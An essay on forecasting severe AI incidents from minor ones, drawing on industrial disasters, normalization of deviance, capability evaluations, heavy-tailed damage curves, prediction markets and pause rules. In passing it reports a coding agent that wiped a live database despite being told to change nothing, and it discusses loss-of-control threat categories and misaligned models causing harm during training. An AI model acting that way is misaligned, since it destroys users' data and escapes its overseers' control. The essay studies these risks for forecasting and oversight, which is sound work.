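Reliability-growth models describe a single system whose failure rate falls as engineers repair it. When a developer replaces its AI model, some old faults disappear and new ones appear, so the failure rate may start falling again from a higher level. The earlier counts are relevant only to the extent that the new model resembles the old one.

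*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used safe driving before a software change to support claims about a driverless car's safety afterwards. They assumed that the change was an improvement. That is reasonable for a small correction to a car's software. It is harder to defend for a more capable AI model, because people may trust it with more dangerous tasks even if it makes fewer mistakes.

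A simple compromise is to discount the whole record once, when the new model is released. Suppose the old model ran for 24 months without a severe incident, and the forecaster uses the weak prior. The chance of a severe incident in the next year is 18% if the record keeps its full weight, 29% at half weight and 42% at a quarter. The forecast rises even though nobody has found anything wrong with the new model, because there is less evidence that it is safe. The weight depends on a judgement about how much has changed, and the developer should choose it before seeing how the new model performs.

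A developer can soon tell from new incidents whether λ has changed, but detecting a change in p takes far longer. At 30 incidents a year and a new model every six months, each model would cause about 15 incidents before its replacement. If p is 1%, there is an 86% chance that none of them would be severe. The developer would therefore have to keep estimating p mainly from incidents caused by models it no longer uses.

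## What if severe incidents have different causes from minor ones?

In the escalation model, every severe incident is a minor one that escalated. But some severe incidents may have causes that never produce minor ones. An estimate of p does not cover these, no matter how many incidents it is based on.

### A second source of severe incidents

Let μ be the rate of severe incidents with such separate causes, and let λ now cover only the other incidents. The two rates of severe incidents add up:

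severe rate = pλ + μ

P(no severe incident by t) = e^(−(pλ + μ)t)

A record of m minor incidents and no severe ones over an exposure T has a probability proportional to

λ^m (1 − p)^m e^(−λT) × e^(−μT)

The minor count m appears only alongside λ and p, so if the forecaster's prior for μ is independent of the priors for λ and p, the posterior for μ depends on the length of the record but not on the number of minor incidents in it.

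Suppose the developer has recorded no severe incidents in 24 months and uses a weak prior for μ, which adds half a severe incident to the record. The chance of a severe incident from a separate cause in the next year is then 18%, whether the record contains 60 minor incidents or 600. With the Beta(2, 198) prior for p, including this second source raises the overall forecast from 20% to 35% after 60 minor incidents, and from 47% to 57% after 600. The 18% depends heavily on the prior, because two years without a severe incident rule out, with 95% confidence, only a μ above about one severe incident every eight months.

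Severe incidents that have already happened are evidence about μ, but the forecaster has to know what caused them, and nested counts do not show this. Each severe incident is also counted in the lower rows of the table, so it looks like a minor incident that escalated even if nothing minor happened first. Suppose that 30 incidents a year have shared causes, 0.5% of them become severe, and separate causes add 0.15 severe incidents a year. Over 20 years, the nested table would show about 603 incidents, six of them severe. A forecaster would put p at 1%, even though only three of the six would have escalated from something minor.

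This mistake does no harm while both rates stay the same, because about 1% of all incidents are severe. It matters when the number of minor incidents changes.

| Incidents a year with shared causes | Forecast chance of a severe incident in a year | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 16% |
| 30 | 26% | 26% |
| 60 | 45% | 36% |

A developer that prevented 80% of its minor incidents would think it had cut the risk of severe ones by more than three-quarters, when the actual reduction was little more than a third. It would be slow to discover the mistake, because severe incidents would now happen only once every five or six years.

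### The Texas City refinery

The clearest evidence for separate causes comes from oil companies that judged their safety by how often workers got hurt. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour.

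The refinery's injury rate was very low. In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall there, its managers had told a senior BP executive that the rate was their best ever. BP's formula counted a death as one injury like any other, so the death hardly affected the rate. Two more workers died in September. BP's executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

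Most injuries at such sites come from simple accidents like falls. Preventing falls did not address the causes of the explosion, which were an overfilled tower, broken instruments and a 1950s-era venting system with no flare to burn off escaping vapour.

Other counts would have been a better warning. Accidental releases from the refinery's equipment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same vent stack had released flammable material eight times before, and the refinery's owners had investigated at most two of those as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level the instrument could measure.

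The size of μ therefore depends on what the forecaster counts. A forecaster counting injuries would have seen the explosion as having a separate cause, while one counting releases or overfilled towers would have seen it as a familiar kind of incident that escalated. As with the offshore cementing problems, though, it was easier to tell in hindsight what to count.

### Deepwater Horizon

Contract workers at Texas City had just returned from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the explosion happened. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) describes an "eerie resemblance" to the Deepwater Horizon disaster five years later. On the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's operator, had flown out partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that led to missed work.

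Transocean had assessed the rig's major hazards in 2004 and made 27 recommendations, nearly all about personal safety and none about blowouts. The two companies had also won 15 government safety awards, whose criteria focused on personal safety.

Here too, more relevant incidents had happened. A little over a month before the disaster, the crew were slow to respond to a kick of fluid into the well. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had also reacted late. Oil and gas reached the rig floor but did not ignite, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not communicate them effectively outside the North Sea. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), discusses kicks as an indicator that companies could track in real time. Transocean responded to the earlier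 findings by saying it was "gratified" that the Board had recognised its commitment to personal safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

Two disasters at sites with good injury records do not prove that injury rates are useless for predicting disasters. If 95% of large sites had good records, about nine in ten explosions would happen at those sites even if a bad record doubled the risk. A proper test would compare many sites, including those where nothing exploded. The causes that investigators identified are stronger evidence against relying on injury rates, because they had little to do with the accidents that injure people one at a time.

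### The case for common causes

The opposing argument is that the deeper causes lie in the organisation, so a badly run company will have more accidents of every kind. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare disasters in several industries and repeatedly find the same conditions, including constant rush, poor incentives and a reluctance to hear bad news. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act. One of their cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted reports of incidents.

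The Texas City investigation partly supports this view. Understaffing, fatigue and budget cuts contributed to the explosion, and all three could plausibly also cause falls. Consultants who surveyed the refinery weeks earlier thought that living with dangerous equipment also made individual workers more tolerant of risk.

In the two-source formula, common causes would make λ and μ rise and fall together from one company to another. The forecaster should then not use independent priors for them, and minor counts would provide evidence about μ. Suppose that half of all companies are careful, with an average of 10 minor incidents a year and a μ of 0.02, and half are careless, with an average of 40 minor incidents a year and a μ of 0.2. A company with 30 minor incidents in a year is about 100,000 times as likely to be careless as careful, so the forecaster should use the higher μ.

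The inference depends on the assumed link between minor and severe incidents, and managers can break that link by working only on minor ones. Workers at the Texas City refinery thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophes. Bonuses depended partly on injury rates. They had also depended on the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed, but the refinery dropped that measure in 2003, and its process-safety manager said completion had fallen since. A forecaster using the method in the example above would have classed the refinery as careful because its injury rate was low.

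Kroll and colleagues also point out that an accident can happen in a complex system even when every part works as its designers specified, because the danger lies in how the parts interact. There may then be no earlier failures to count, which weakens the case for forecasting from minor incidents. An auditor might still see the organisational causes, but auditing staffing and incentives is a different method from counting incidents.

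### Normalization of deviance

Organisations can also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and described a "normalization of deviance", in which people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the Shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until a launch in freezing weather killed seven astronauts.

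Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They trace the drift to four mechanisms:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to delay.
- People treat past success as evidence of safety.
- Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from reaching those who could act on them.
- Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

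They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the last mechanism. Boeing's own employees did much of the plane's certification work on the regulator's behalf. They argue that AI companies similarly set and enforce their own safety rules to a large extent, and that all four mechanisms already operate at these companies.

Harmless incidents are evidence about p, as the beta posterior shows, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call the inference from past success to safety logically invalid. But harmless incidents are weaker evidence than people tend to think. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's final launch, and Laplace's rule would still have given the next flight a 1 in 26 chance of ending in one. That estimate also assumed the usual launch conditions, but the cold on the day of the launch changed p.

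Normalization would therefore make counts of minor incidents misleading, because staff stop reporting problems they have come to regard as normal, which lowers the count, and stop correcting them, which raises p. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring new evidence of safety for each generation of AI systems, whatever happened with the last one. However, they chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. Many organisations with the same habits may never have a disaster, so forecasters have a reason to distrust a low forecast but cannot use the paper to calculate a better one.

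### Which AI incidents are warnings of worse?

For AI, the importance of μ probably varies with the kind of harm. For agents that delete the wrong files, pλ should cover much of the risk. But most chatbot errors are unrelated to an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. An attacker needs a capable model, laboratory skills and a motive, and a count of invented citations isn't evidence about any of these. It would be more relevant to count cases in which a model gave dangerous biological help despite its safeguards, since these would be comparable to the releases at Texas City.

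Loss of control is harder to classify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three degrees by how much damage an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a live database after being told to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The playbook puts the line between deviations and the other two degrees at roughly $1.4 billion of damage.

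Stix and colleagues leave open which deviations are warnings of something worse, how far anyone can extrapolate from them, and how people should respond. These questions are hard partly because the degrees differ in more than size. The agent that wiped the database did not try to prevent anyone from stopping it, so we can learn little from that case about a system that would.

The causes of deviations differ too. Stix and colleagues separate misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, from pure malfunction. Their example of a malfunction is an early language model that was asked about the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and explained the word "distribute" instead. Counting that together with an agent that evades its instructions mixes incidents with different causes, just as adding falls to gas releases does.

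A long run of contained deviations may not be evidence about p. Stix and colleagues argue that a system can cause loss of control only if it has enough capability, access and permissions to do so. As long as no system has these, no deviation can escalate that far. Today's record would therefore be harmless whether or not deviations will lead to disaster once systems do have them.

### Precursor capabilities may come too late

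AI developers also test their models for "precursor capabilities", skills they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous ones. These are conditions rather than incidents, so developers could in principle use them to anticipate severe harms that no minor incident precedes.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that using precursors to warn of dangerous capabilities relies on two poorly supported assumptions, that measurable precursors exist and that testers will detect them before the dangerous capability arrives. The second assumption can fail if tests are too rare. If a developer tests every six months and the precursor appears four months before the dangerous capability, there is only a two-in-three chance that a test will fall between them. More frequent testing would fix that, but it wouldn't help if both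 capabilities appeared together, perhaps because a single advance produced them.

Capability can jump suddenly even without a new model. In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A developer relying on the 5% result would have thought the capability was a long way off.

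Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem worse for misaligned systems than for misuse. A developer that discovers a dangerous skill after training can still withhold the model from people who might misuse it, but a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use. They show that warnings can fail, but not how often. The count of minor incidents could therefore stay level while μ rises from almost nothing between one model and the next.

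### Extrapolating beyond the worst incident on record

Instead of dividing incidents into minor and severe, a forecaster can fit a curve to the damage they cause and extend it to disasters that have not happened yet. Such curves often have heavy tails, which means that very large losses are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. The usual choice is the generalized Pareto distribution, which Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses in a theoretical model of AI damage without fitting it to data. Among incidents that cause damage above a threshold u, the share that cause more than y is

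P(Y > y) = (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. When β = ξu, the formula reduces to a simple power law with the exponent α = 1/ξ:

P(Y > y) = (u/y)^α

Suppose the developer's 60 incidents each caused more than $1 million of damage and the best estimate of α is 1. The standard error of that estimate is about α/√60, or 0.13, so the 95% range is roughly 0.75 to 1.25. The table shows the chance that a given incident's damage exceeds each of two much larger amounts.

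| Exponent α | More than $1 billion | More than $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.25 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 32 million |

At 30 incidents a year, the developer should expect a billion-dollar incident every 6 years if α is 0.75 and every 190 years if it is 1.25. The data fit both about equally well. An error of δ in the exponent changes the forecast by a factor of (y/u)^δ, so the forecast error grows with the distance from the data. The average damage is finite only if α is above 1.

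With an α of 1, about 54 of the 60 incidents would have caused less than $10 million of damage, and the worst would typically have caused about $90 million. The forecast for a billion-dollar incident therefore comes almost entirely from incidents at least a hundred times smaller. Using it means assuming that the same curve continues beyond the worst incident on record. That assumption could fail in two ways that would not be visible in the 60 incidents. The curve may bend down because something limits the damage, as it did for long absences in the workplace injury data, or a separate cause may add disasters that do not belong on the curve, meaning that μ is not zero.

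### When the forecast itself may be wrong

Such calculations can produce very small probabilities, and these deserve the least trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

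In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

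The correction hardly matters for common risks, but it can matter a lot for rare ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the escalation model is wrong for the developer, and that the risk of a severe incident in the next year would then be 50%. The forecast rises from 28% to 29%. Now suppose the model puts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster at 1 in 100,000, but the chance is 1 in 1,000 if the model is wrong. With the same 5% chance of error, the overall probability is about 1 in 17,000, six times the model's figure.

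One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate already close to zero can hardly fall any further, so almost any correction will raise it. A more serious difficulty is that the risk under a flawed argument is a guess. Replacing the 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 100 would make the resulting probability nearly ten times as high, without any new evidence.

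Ord and colleagues suggest looking for a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses, since the two are less likely to both be wrong than either is alone. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the second argument could be an analysis of the steps an attacker would have to complete and the chance of success at each. A count of minor incidents from another database would not help, because it would miss the same causes.

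## How can forecasts of AI incidents be checked?

The simplest way to check a forecast is to wait and compare it with what happened. In 2025, forecasters made several predictions about AI incidents, and about a year of data has come in since. Some are about how many incidents a database will record, and others are about a disaster of a stated size. Unlike the escalation model's forecasts, none of the disaster predictions is based on incident counts.

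### Forecasts of the total

At a forecasting hackathon in 2025, a team trained a model on the AI Incident Database and projected that the number of incidents recorded per year would grow 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The model is a Poisson regression in which the mean yearly count grows exponentially. It allows growth to speed up from 2021 and gives more weight to recent years. A second model divides the total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. Neither model includes the severity of incidents.

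The central forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. The multiples of 6 and 11 come from dividing the ends of that interval by 215, the team's count for 2024. Dividing by the model's forecast for 2025 instead gives multiples of about 4 and 8.

The team backtested the model by training it only on earlier years and then forecasting a year whose total was already known. For 2022, 2023 and 2024 the model forecast 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the recorded totals were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 16 incidents, against 26 for a baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024. The backtest also contains some hindsight, because the team added the hinge after seeing that counts had risen from 2021.

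The model's 90% intervals contained the recorded total in all three years. This is weak evidence that the intervals are accurate, because the team had adjusted their width using the same three years, and a narrower setting missed the 2023 total. Even without any adjustment, intervals that contain the total only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of containing it in all three years.

The year 2025 is a better test. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 incidents for that year, so the forecast of 302 was 17% too low, even though the team had part of the year's data. Some of the gap may come from different versions of the database, since Stanford HAI counts 233 incidents for 2024 and the team counted 215. Comparing growth rates avoids most of that problem. The model predicted a 40% increase, but the recorded increase was 55%. The model's forecasts were also too low in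 all three backtests, so it probably tends to underestimate growth.

The model was less accurate in forecasting the mix of incident types. It predicted that recorded cases of misinformation would rise from 40 to 64 and cases of discrimination and toxic content from 26 to 37, but Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

The model forecasts 438 incidents for 2026. Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1361 by the end of January and Incident 1618 by the end of July. That is 257 additions in six months, or about 510 a year. But many of the added incidents happened in earlier years. At least 15 of the 148 added between May and July concern Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search for older cases there. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on how a few editors spend their time.

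### The projection from OECD data

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* gives three scenarios for the number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. By 2030, the monitor would record about 1,000 a month in the middle scenario and more than 2,500 in the worst. In the best scenario, the count would fall after 2025, possibly to below its 2024 level. The scenarios can't be scored because the paper gives no probabilities for them and together they allow almost any outcome.

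It is hard to tell which scenario is closest so far, because the OECD changed the software that classifies events in November 2024, a month after the projection's data end, and has been relabelling older entries since. The old series peaked at 844 a month in early 2024. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 in January 2026 under the new method, but that figure leaves out hazards.

The monitor's running total includes hazards, but it grows erratically. The OECD listed about 16,300 entries on July 9, 2026, about 17,050 on September 16, and about 18,900 on November 10. The total grew by roughly 330 a month over the summer and by more than 1,000 a month in the autumn. The summer pace is far below the 2024 peak, while the autumn pace would put the monitor at the middle scenario's level for 2030 four years early. The jump may reflect a real increase, or the OECD may have added or relabelled old entries.

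Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by naming the exact data that will settle the forecast. The AI Incident Database has weekly snapshots going back to March 2021, so a forecaster could specify the 2027 total in the last snapshot of March 2028. Later revisions would then not affect the result, although changes in how editors work still could.

### Markets and crowds

Other forecasts estimate the chance of severe harm directly. In Manifold's prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, about 70 traders have bet on whether AI will cause a disaster with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The market's prices are the traders' collective estimates, which changed as follows between Manifold's July 2025 and October figures.

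| Disaster by the end of | July 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

The falls for 2025 and 2026 are about as large as one would expect after three months without a disaster, so they are not evidence that traders had learned something about AI.

Under the market's rules, the harm must come from a single event, a sufficiently advanced AI must have caused it directly, and falls in share prices generally don't count. If a year contains only borderline cases, the market's creator plans to void the question for that year. These rules can be hard to apply. Atherton lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. A strike by AI-led military hardware counts only if the operators did not intend it and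 it would not have happened under manual control. Even with a death toll above 100, whether this one counts would depend on what the targeting system did.

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* uses the same harm threshold, at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its 135 forecasters put the chance at 75%. In October 2025, Metaculus showed 80% for this question and 40% for a version that requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage.

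The two questions are nested, meaning every disaster that counts for the second also counts for the first. Their forecasts can therefore be checked against each other without waiting for a disaster. If disasters follow a Poisson process with a known rate, an 80% chance of at least one implies an average of −ln(0.2), or 1.61 disasters, and a 40% chance implies −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Dividing the second average by the first gives an escalation probability of 32%, which is the chance that a disaster counted by the first question also counts for the second.

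That is very high. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, only 1 in 200 disasters costing at least $1 billion would reach $200 billion, and 1 in 10 disasters killing at least 100 people would kill at least 1,000. The forecasters may believe that AI disasters will be unusually extreme. Or the two percentages may come from different people who never compared them, since only 41 people answered the question about the more severe disaster and 141 answered the other.

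Another market, Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, uses separate severity bands for harm within three days. Adding the bands from the top down gives a 35% probability of at least 100 deaths or $100 million in damage, and a 15% probability of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. The market has three traders, so these probabilities are little more than a few people's opinions.

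### Why one disaster cannot settle a forecast

Forecasters often check forecasts with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome 100% scores zero, and lower probabilities score lower. The scores add up over time, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a severe incident at 5% and another puts it at 10%.

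| | 5% forecast | 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year without a severe incident | −0.051 | −0.105 |
| Year with one | −3.00 | −2.30 |

Each quiet year puts the 5% forecaster ahead by 0.054, and each year with a severe incident puts the 10% forecaster ahead by 0.69. A total lead of 3 would mean that the record was about 20 times as likely under one forecast as under the other, which most people would accept as good evidence. If 10% is correct, the second forecaster gains on average

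0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.021 a year

and needs about 145 years to build up a lead of 3. If 5% is correct, the first forecaster needs about 180 years.

Over a shorter period, the worse forecast can easily score better. If the true chance of a disaster is 10% a year, there is still a 35% chance of ten quiet years, after which a forecaster who said 5% would be ahead of one who said 10%. If no disaster in 2025 met Manifold's conditions, the July price of 15% scores −0.16, while a forecast of 1% would have scored −0.01. But the quiet year was only 1.16 times as likely under the 1% forecast, so it is only weak evidence against the traders' price.

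Forecasting for many developers at once would make the forecasts easier to check. One year of data from 150 similar companies would be as informative as 150 years of data from one company if the incidents were independent. They would not be independent if the companies used the same few models.

### Forecasting moderate incidents from minor ones

Forecasters can test a method faster with nested severity categories, by using the count of incidents at the lowest level to predict incidents at a middle level. Middle-level incidents are common enough to score these predictions within a year or two. If the predictions are poor, there is little reason to trust the method for severe incidents.

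The developer in the earlier examples has 30 incidents a year, of which six are at least moderate. Suppose the incident rate doubles, from 7.5 a quarter to 15. A forecaster who uses all incidents, and assumes that one in five is still moderate or worse, expects 3 such incidents a quarter. A second forecaster, who uses only the past record of moderate or worse incidents, still expects 1.5. If four happen in the next quarter, the Poisson probability of that result is 16.8% under the first forecast and 4.7% under the second. The log scores are −1.78 and −3.06, so the first forecaster scores higher by 1.27. If only one happens, the second forecaster scores higher by 0.81.

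If the first forecaster is right, the lead grows by an average of 0.58 a quarter and passes 3 after about five quarters. Distinguishing a 5% annual chance from a 10% one took more than a century, although those rates also differ by a factor of two. In practice, the rival forecaster would notice the extra moderate incidents and adjust, so the lead would grow more slowly.

Comparing the forecast with a rival is essential. While incident rates are steady, both forecasts are 1.5 moderate incidents a quarter and both score well, so a good score is not evidence that minor incidents add information. That can be tested only in periods when the minor count changes. The developer should also fix the severity levels and record each forecast before the quarter begins, and someone who has not seen the forecasts should grade the incidents.

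We can already run a version of this test on driverless cars, using serious injuries as the middle level between any injury and death. For Waymo's latest quarter, which had no new serious crashes, the forecast with the weak prior beat the one that relied heavily on human drivers' crashes by 1.04 in log score. A few more quarters like this would be fairly strong evidence against the forecast that relied on human drivers' crashes.

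For other uses of AI, prediction markets could supply forecasts at the middle levels of severity. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance that a loss of control incident would cause over $100 million of damage during the year. One result would show little about the accuracy of such forecasts, but a yearly series of questions with thresholds of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million would produce more. Forecasters could then check whether those who were accurate at one threshold were also accurate at the next.

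### Does success at the middle level support the last step?

Predicting moderate incidents well gives limited support to forecasts of severe ones. It suggests that the counts are reasonably consistent and that minor and moderate incidents share causes. It provides no direct evidence about how often moderate incidents become severe, or about μ, the rate of severe incidents with separate causes. The power law for workplace injuries, for example, fitted absences of up to 30 days but not longer ones, and a refinery could predict broken bones from counts of bruises without learning anything about its risk of explosions.

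Failing the middle-level test is more informative than passing it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the model works for severe incidents. Suppose also that the model has a 90% chance of passing the test if it does work for them, and a 60% chance if it does not, because minor and moderate incidents can share causes that severe ones lack. With these invented figures, a pass raises the forecaster's confidence from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

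The forecaster can strengthen the test by choosing a middle severity level close to the top and by reading the reports of moderate incidents to see whether they could have become severe. An incident in which an agent deleted a customer's files and only a backup prevented a severe loss is relevant to a forecast of severe losses. Predicting moderate incidents well has little bearing on such losses if the incidents are mostly embarrassing chatbot replies.

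### Is the escalation probability constant?

The forecaster should also test the assumption that p stays the same, for example by comparing the severe share in two periods. In the wind-shear records that Flores and colleagues studied, 13 of 686 cases were major or worse in the earlier period and 7 of 1,950 in the later one. The earlier period contained 26% of all cases, so if the share had been constant, each of those 20 cases would have had a 26% chance of falling in it. The chance that 13 or more would do so is about 1 in 3,500, so the recorded share almost certainly changed.

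The same calculation can compare two AI systems, but only if their developers grade incidents the same way. Otherwise, part of any difference would come from the definitions, as with the federal and Waymo figures for serious crashes.

A change in p is much harder to detect when severe incidents are rare. The table shows how many incidents the developer needs for a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

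| Change | Incidents needed | Time at 30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse share doubles from 20% to 40% | 35 | 14 months |
| p doubles from 1% to 2%, old p known exactly | about 900 | 30 years |
| p doubles from 1% to 2%, old p estimated from data | about 1,800 before and 1,800 after | 60 years before and 60 after |

In the second row, the developer would expect 9 severe incidents among the 900 if p were still 1%, and 18 if p had doubled. It would conclude that p had risen if it saw 15 or more. The third row needs more data because the old estimate of 1% is itself uncertain.

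A developer with 30 incidents a year therefore cannot confirm that p is constant. The moderate share is a useful early warning, but it would miss a change that affects only the last step, such as a backup that no longer works.

Staged tests could provide more cases to check forecasts against. A developer could give an AI agent 900 faulty commands in a copy of its real working environment and count how many get past every safeguard, perhaps within days. Repeating the test after each model release would show whether the safeguards had become weaker. The results would apply only to the kinds of faults the developer thought to stage, and only if the agent behaved in the test as it does in real use.

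## Should a forecast trigger a pause in deployment?

A developer whose forecast has risen, or whose staged tests have gone badly, has to decide whether to keep its AI system running. Pausing deployment avoids some risk of a severe incident but gives up whatever the system would have earned or done for its users. Let Δ be the amount by which a month's pause cuts the chance of a severe incident, L the loss such an incident would cause, and C the cost of the month's pause. The pause is worthwhile if

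Δ × L > C

Suppose a severe incident would cost $10 billion and each month of pause costs $50 million. To justify its cost, the pause must reduce the monthly probability of a severe incident by more than half a percentage point ($50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.005).

The developer with 60 incidents in 24 months, one of them severe, has about a 2.9% chance of another severe incident next month. If that incident would cause a $10 billion loss, a pause that removed all of the risk would save $290 million on average, nearly six times the cost of the pause. But $10 billion is a lot for one incident. At the same risk, the pause isn't worthwhile if the loss is below about $1.7 billion.

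### What the simple rule leaves out

If nothing changes during the pause, the same calculation will favor pausing again next month, and the system will stay off forever. A temporary pause makes sense only if the developer uses it to repair or learn something. Suppose the monthly risk is 0.3%. Each month of pause then avoids $30 million in expected losses and costs $50 million. But if a two-month pause allows a repair that halves the risk for the following year, the repair avoids another $180 million in expected losses, more than the pause's net cost of $40 million. The developer should then pause even though the risk is below the break-even level of 0.5%, unless it could make the same repair with the system running.

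Uncertainty about p, the escalation probability, has little effect on a decision about the next month, because the average loss depends almost entirely on the mean risk. It matters more when the developer could reduce the uncertainty by testing. Suppose the monthly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.7%. The mean is 0.4%, so running the system is worth $10 million a month after subtracting the expected loss. If the developer knew the true risk, it would keep running at 0.1%, for a net gain of $40 million a month, and stop at 0.7%, so its gain would average $20 million a month. Pausing for a month to run staged tests that revealed the true risk would cost $10 million, which the developer would on average recover in the following month.

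The developer would learn very little by waiting for more incidents while the system runs, because a year without a severe incident is almost as likely at the higher risk (92%) as at the lower one (99%).

The rule also treats the loss as a known sum of money. If severe incidents start at $1 billion and follow a power law up to $1 trillion, the average loss is about $4 billion with an exponent of 1.25, $7 billion with an exponent of 1, and $14 billion with an exponent of 0.75. The monthly risk that justifies a $50 million pause then falls from 1.2% to 0.4%. Some losses can't be priced. Deaths and a permanent loss of control also can't be reversed, while a pause can, which is a reason to pause at a lower risk than the rule gives.

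A company that considers only its own losses will usually decide to continue deployment, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $2 billion, a $50 million pause is worthwhile for them only when the risk exceeds 2.5% a month, five times the threshold for a $10 billion loss.

Finally, a pause can move risk elsewhere. Suppose the system's risk is 1% a month and 80% of its use would switch to rival systems during a pause. If the rivals are equally risky per task, total risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points, worth $20 million. The company still loses $50 million, but society loses much less, because most users still get their work done. If the rivals are more than 1.25 times as risky, the pause raises total risk, and at 1.5 times the increase is 0.2 percentage points.

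### False alarms

A trigger rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires an action once a count or forecast passes a stated level. The developer might decide to pause for a month whenever it records eight or more incidents in a month. It averages 2.5 a month, and the Poisson chance of eight or more is 0.42%. If a rule has a chance q of firing in any one month when nothing has changed, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

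1 − (1 − q)^12

which here is 5%. The table compares three thresholds. The middle column uses the earlier example of clustering, in which each fault causes about six incidents.

| Pause at | False alarm within a year, independent incidents | False alarm within a year, clustered incidents | Doubled rate detected within 3 months, independent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a month | 40% | 85% | 77% |
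| 7 a month | 16% | 77% | 56% |
| 8 a month | 5% | 69% | 35% |

If incidents are independent, the developer can choose between frequent false alarms and slow detection. If each pause costs $50 million, false alarms would cost an average of $25 million a year with a threshold of six incidents and $2.5 million with a threshold of eight. If incidents cluster, even the strictest of these thresholds is unreliable. A developer should therefore count faults instead of incidents, or at least base the threshold on how much its own incident counts have varied in the past.

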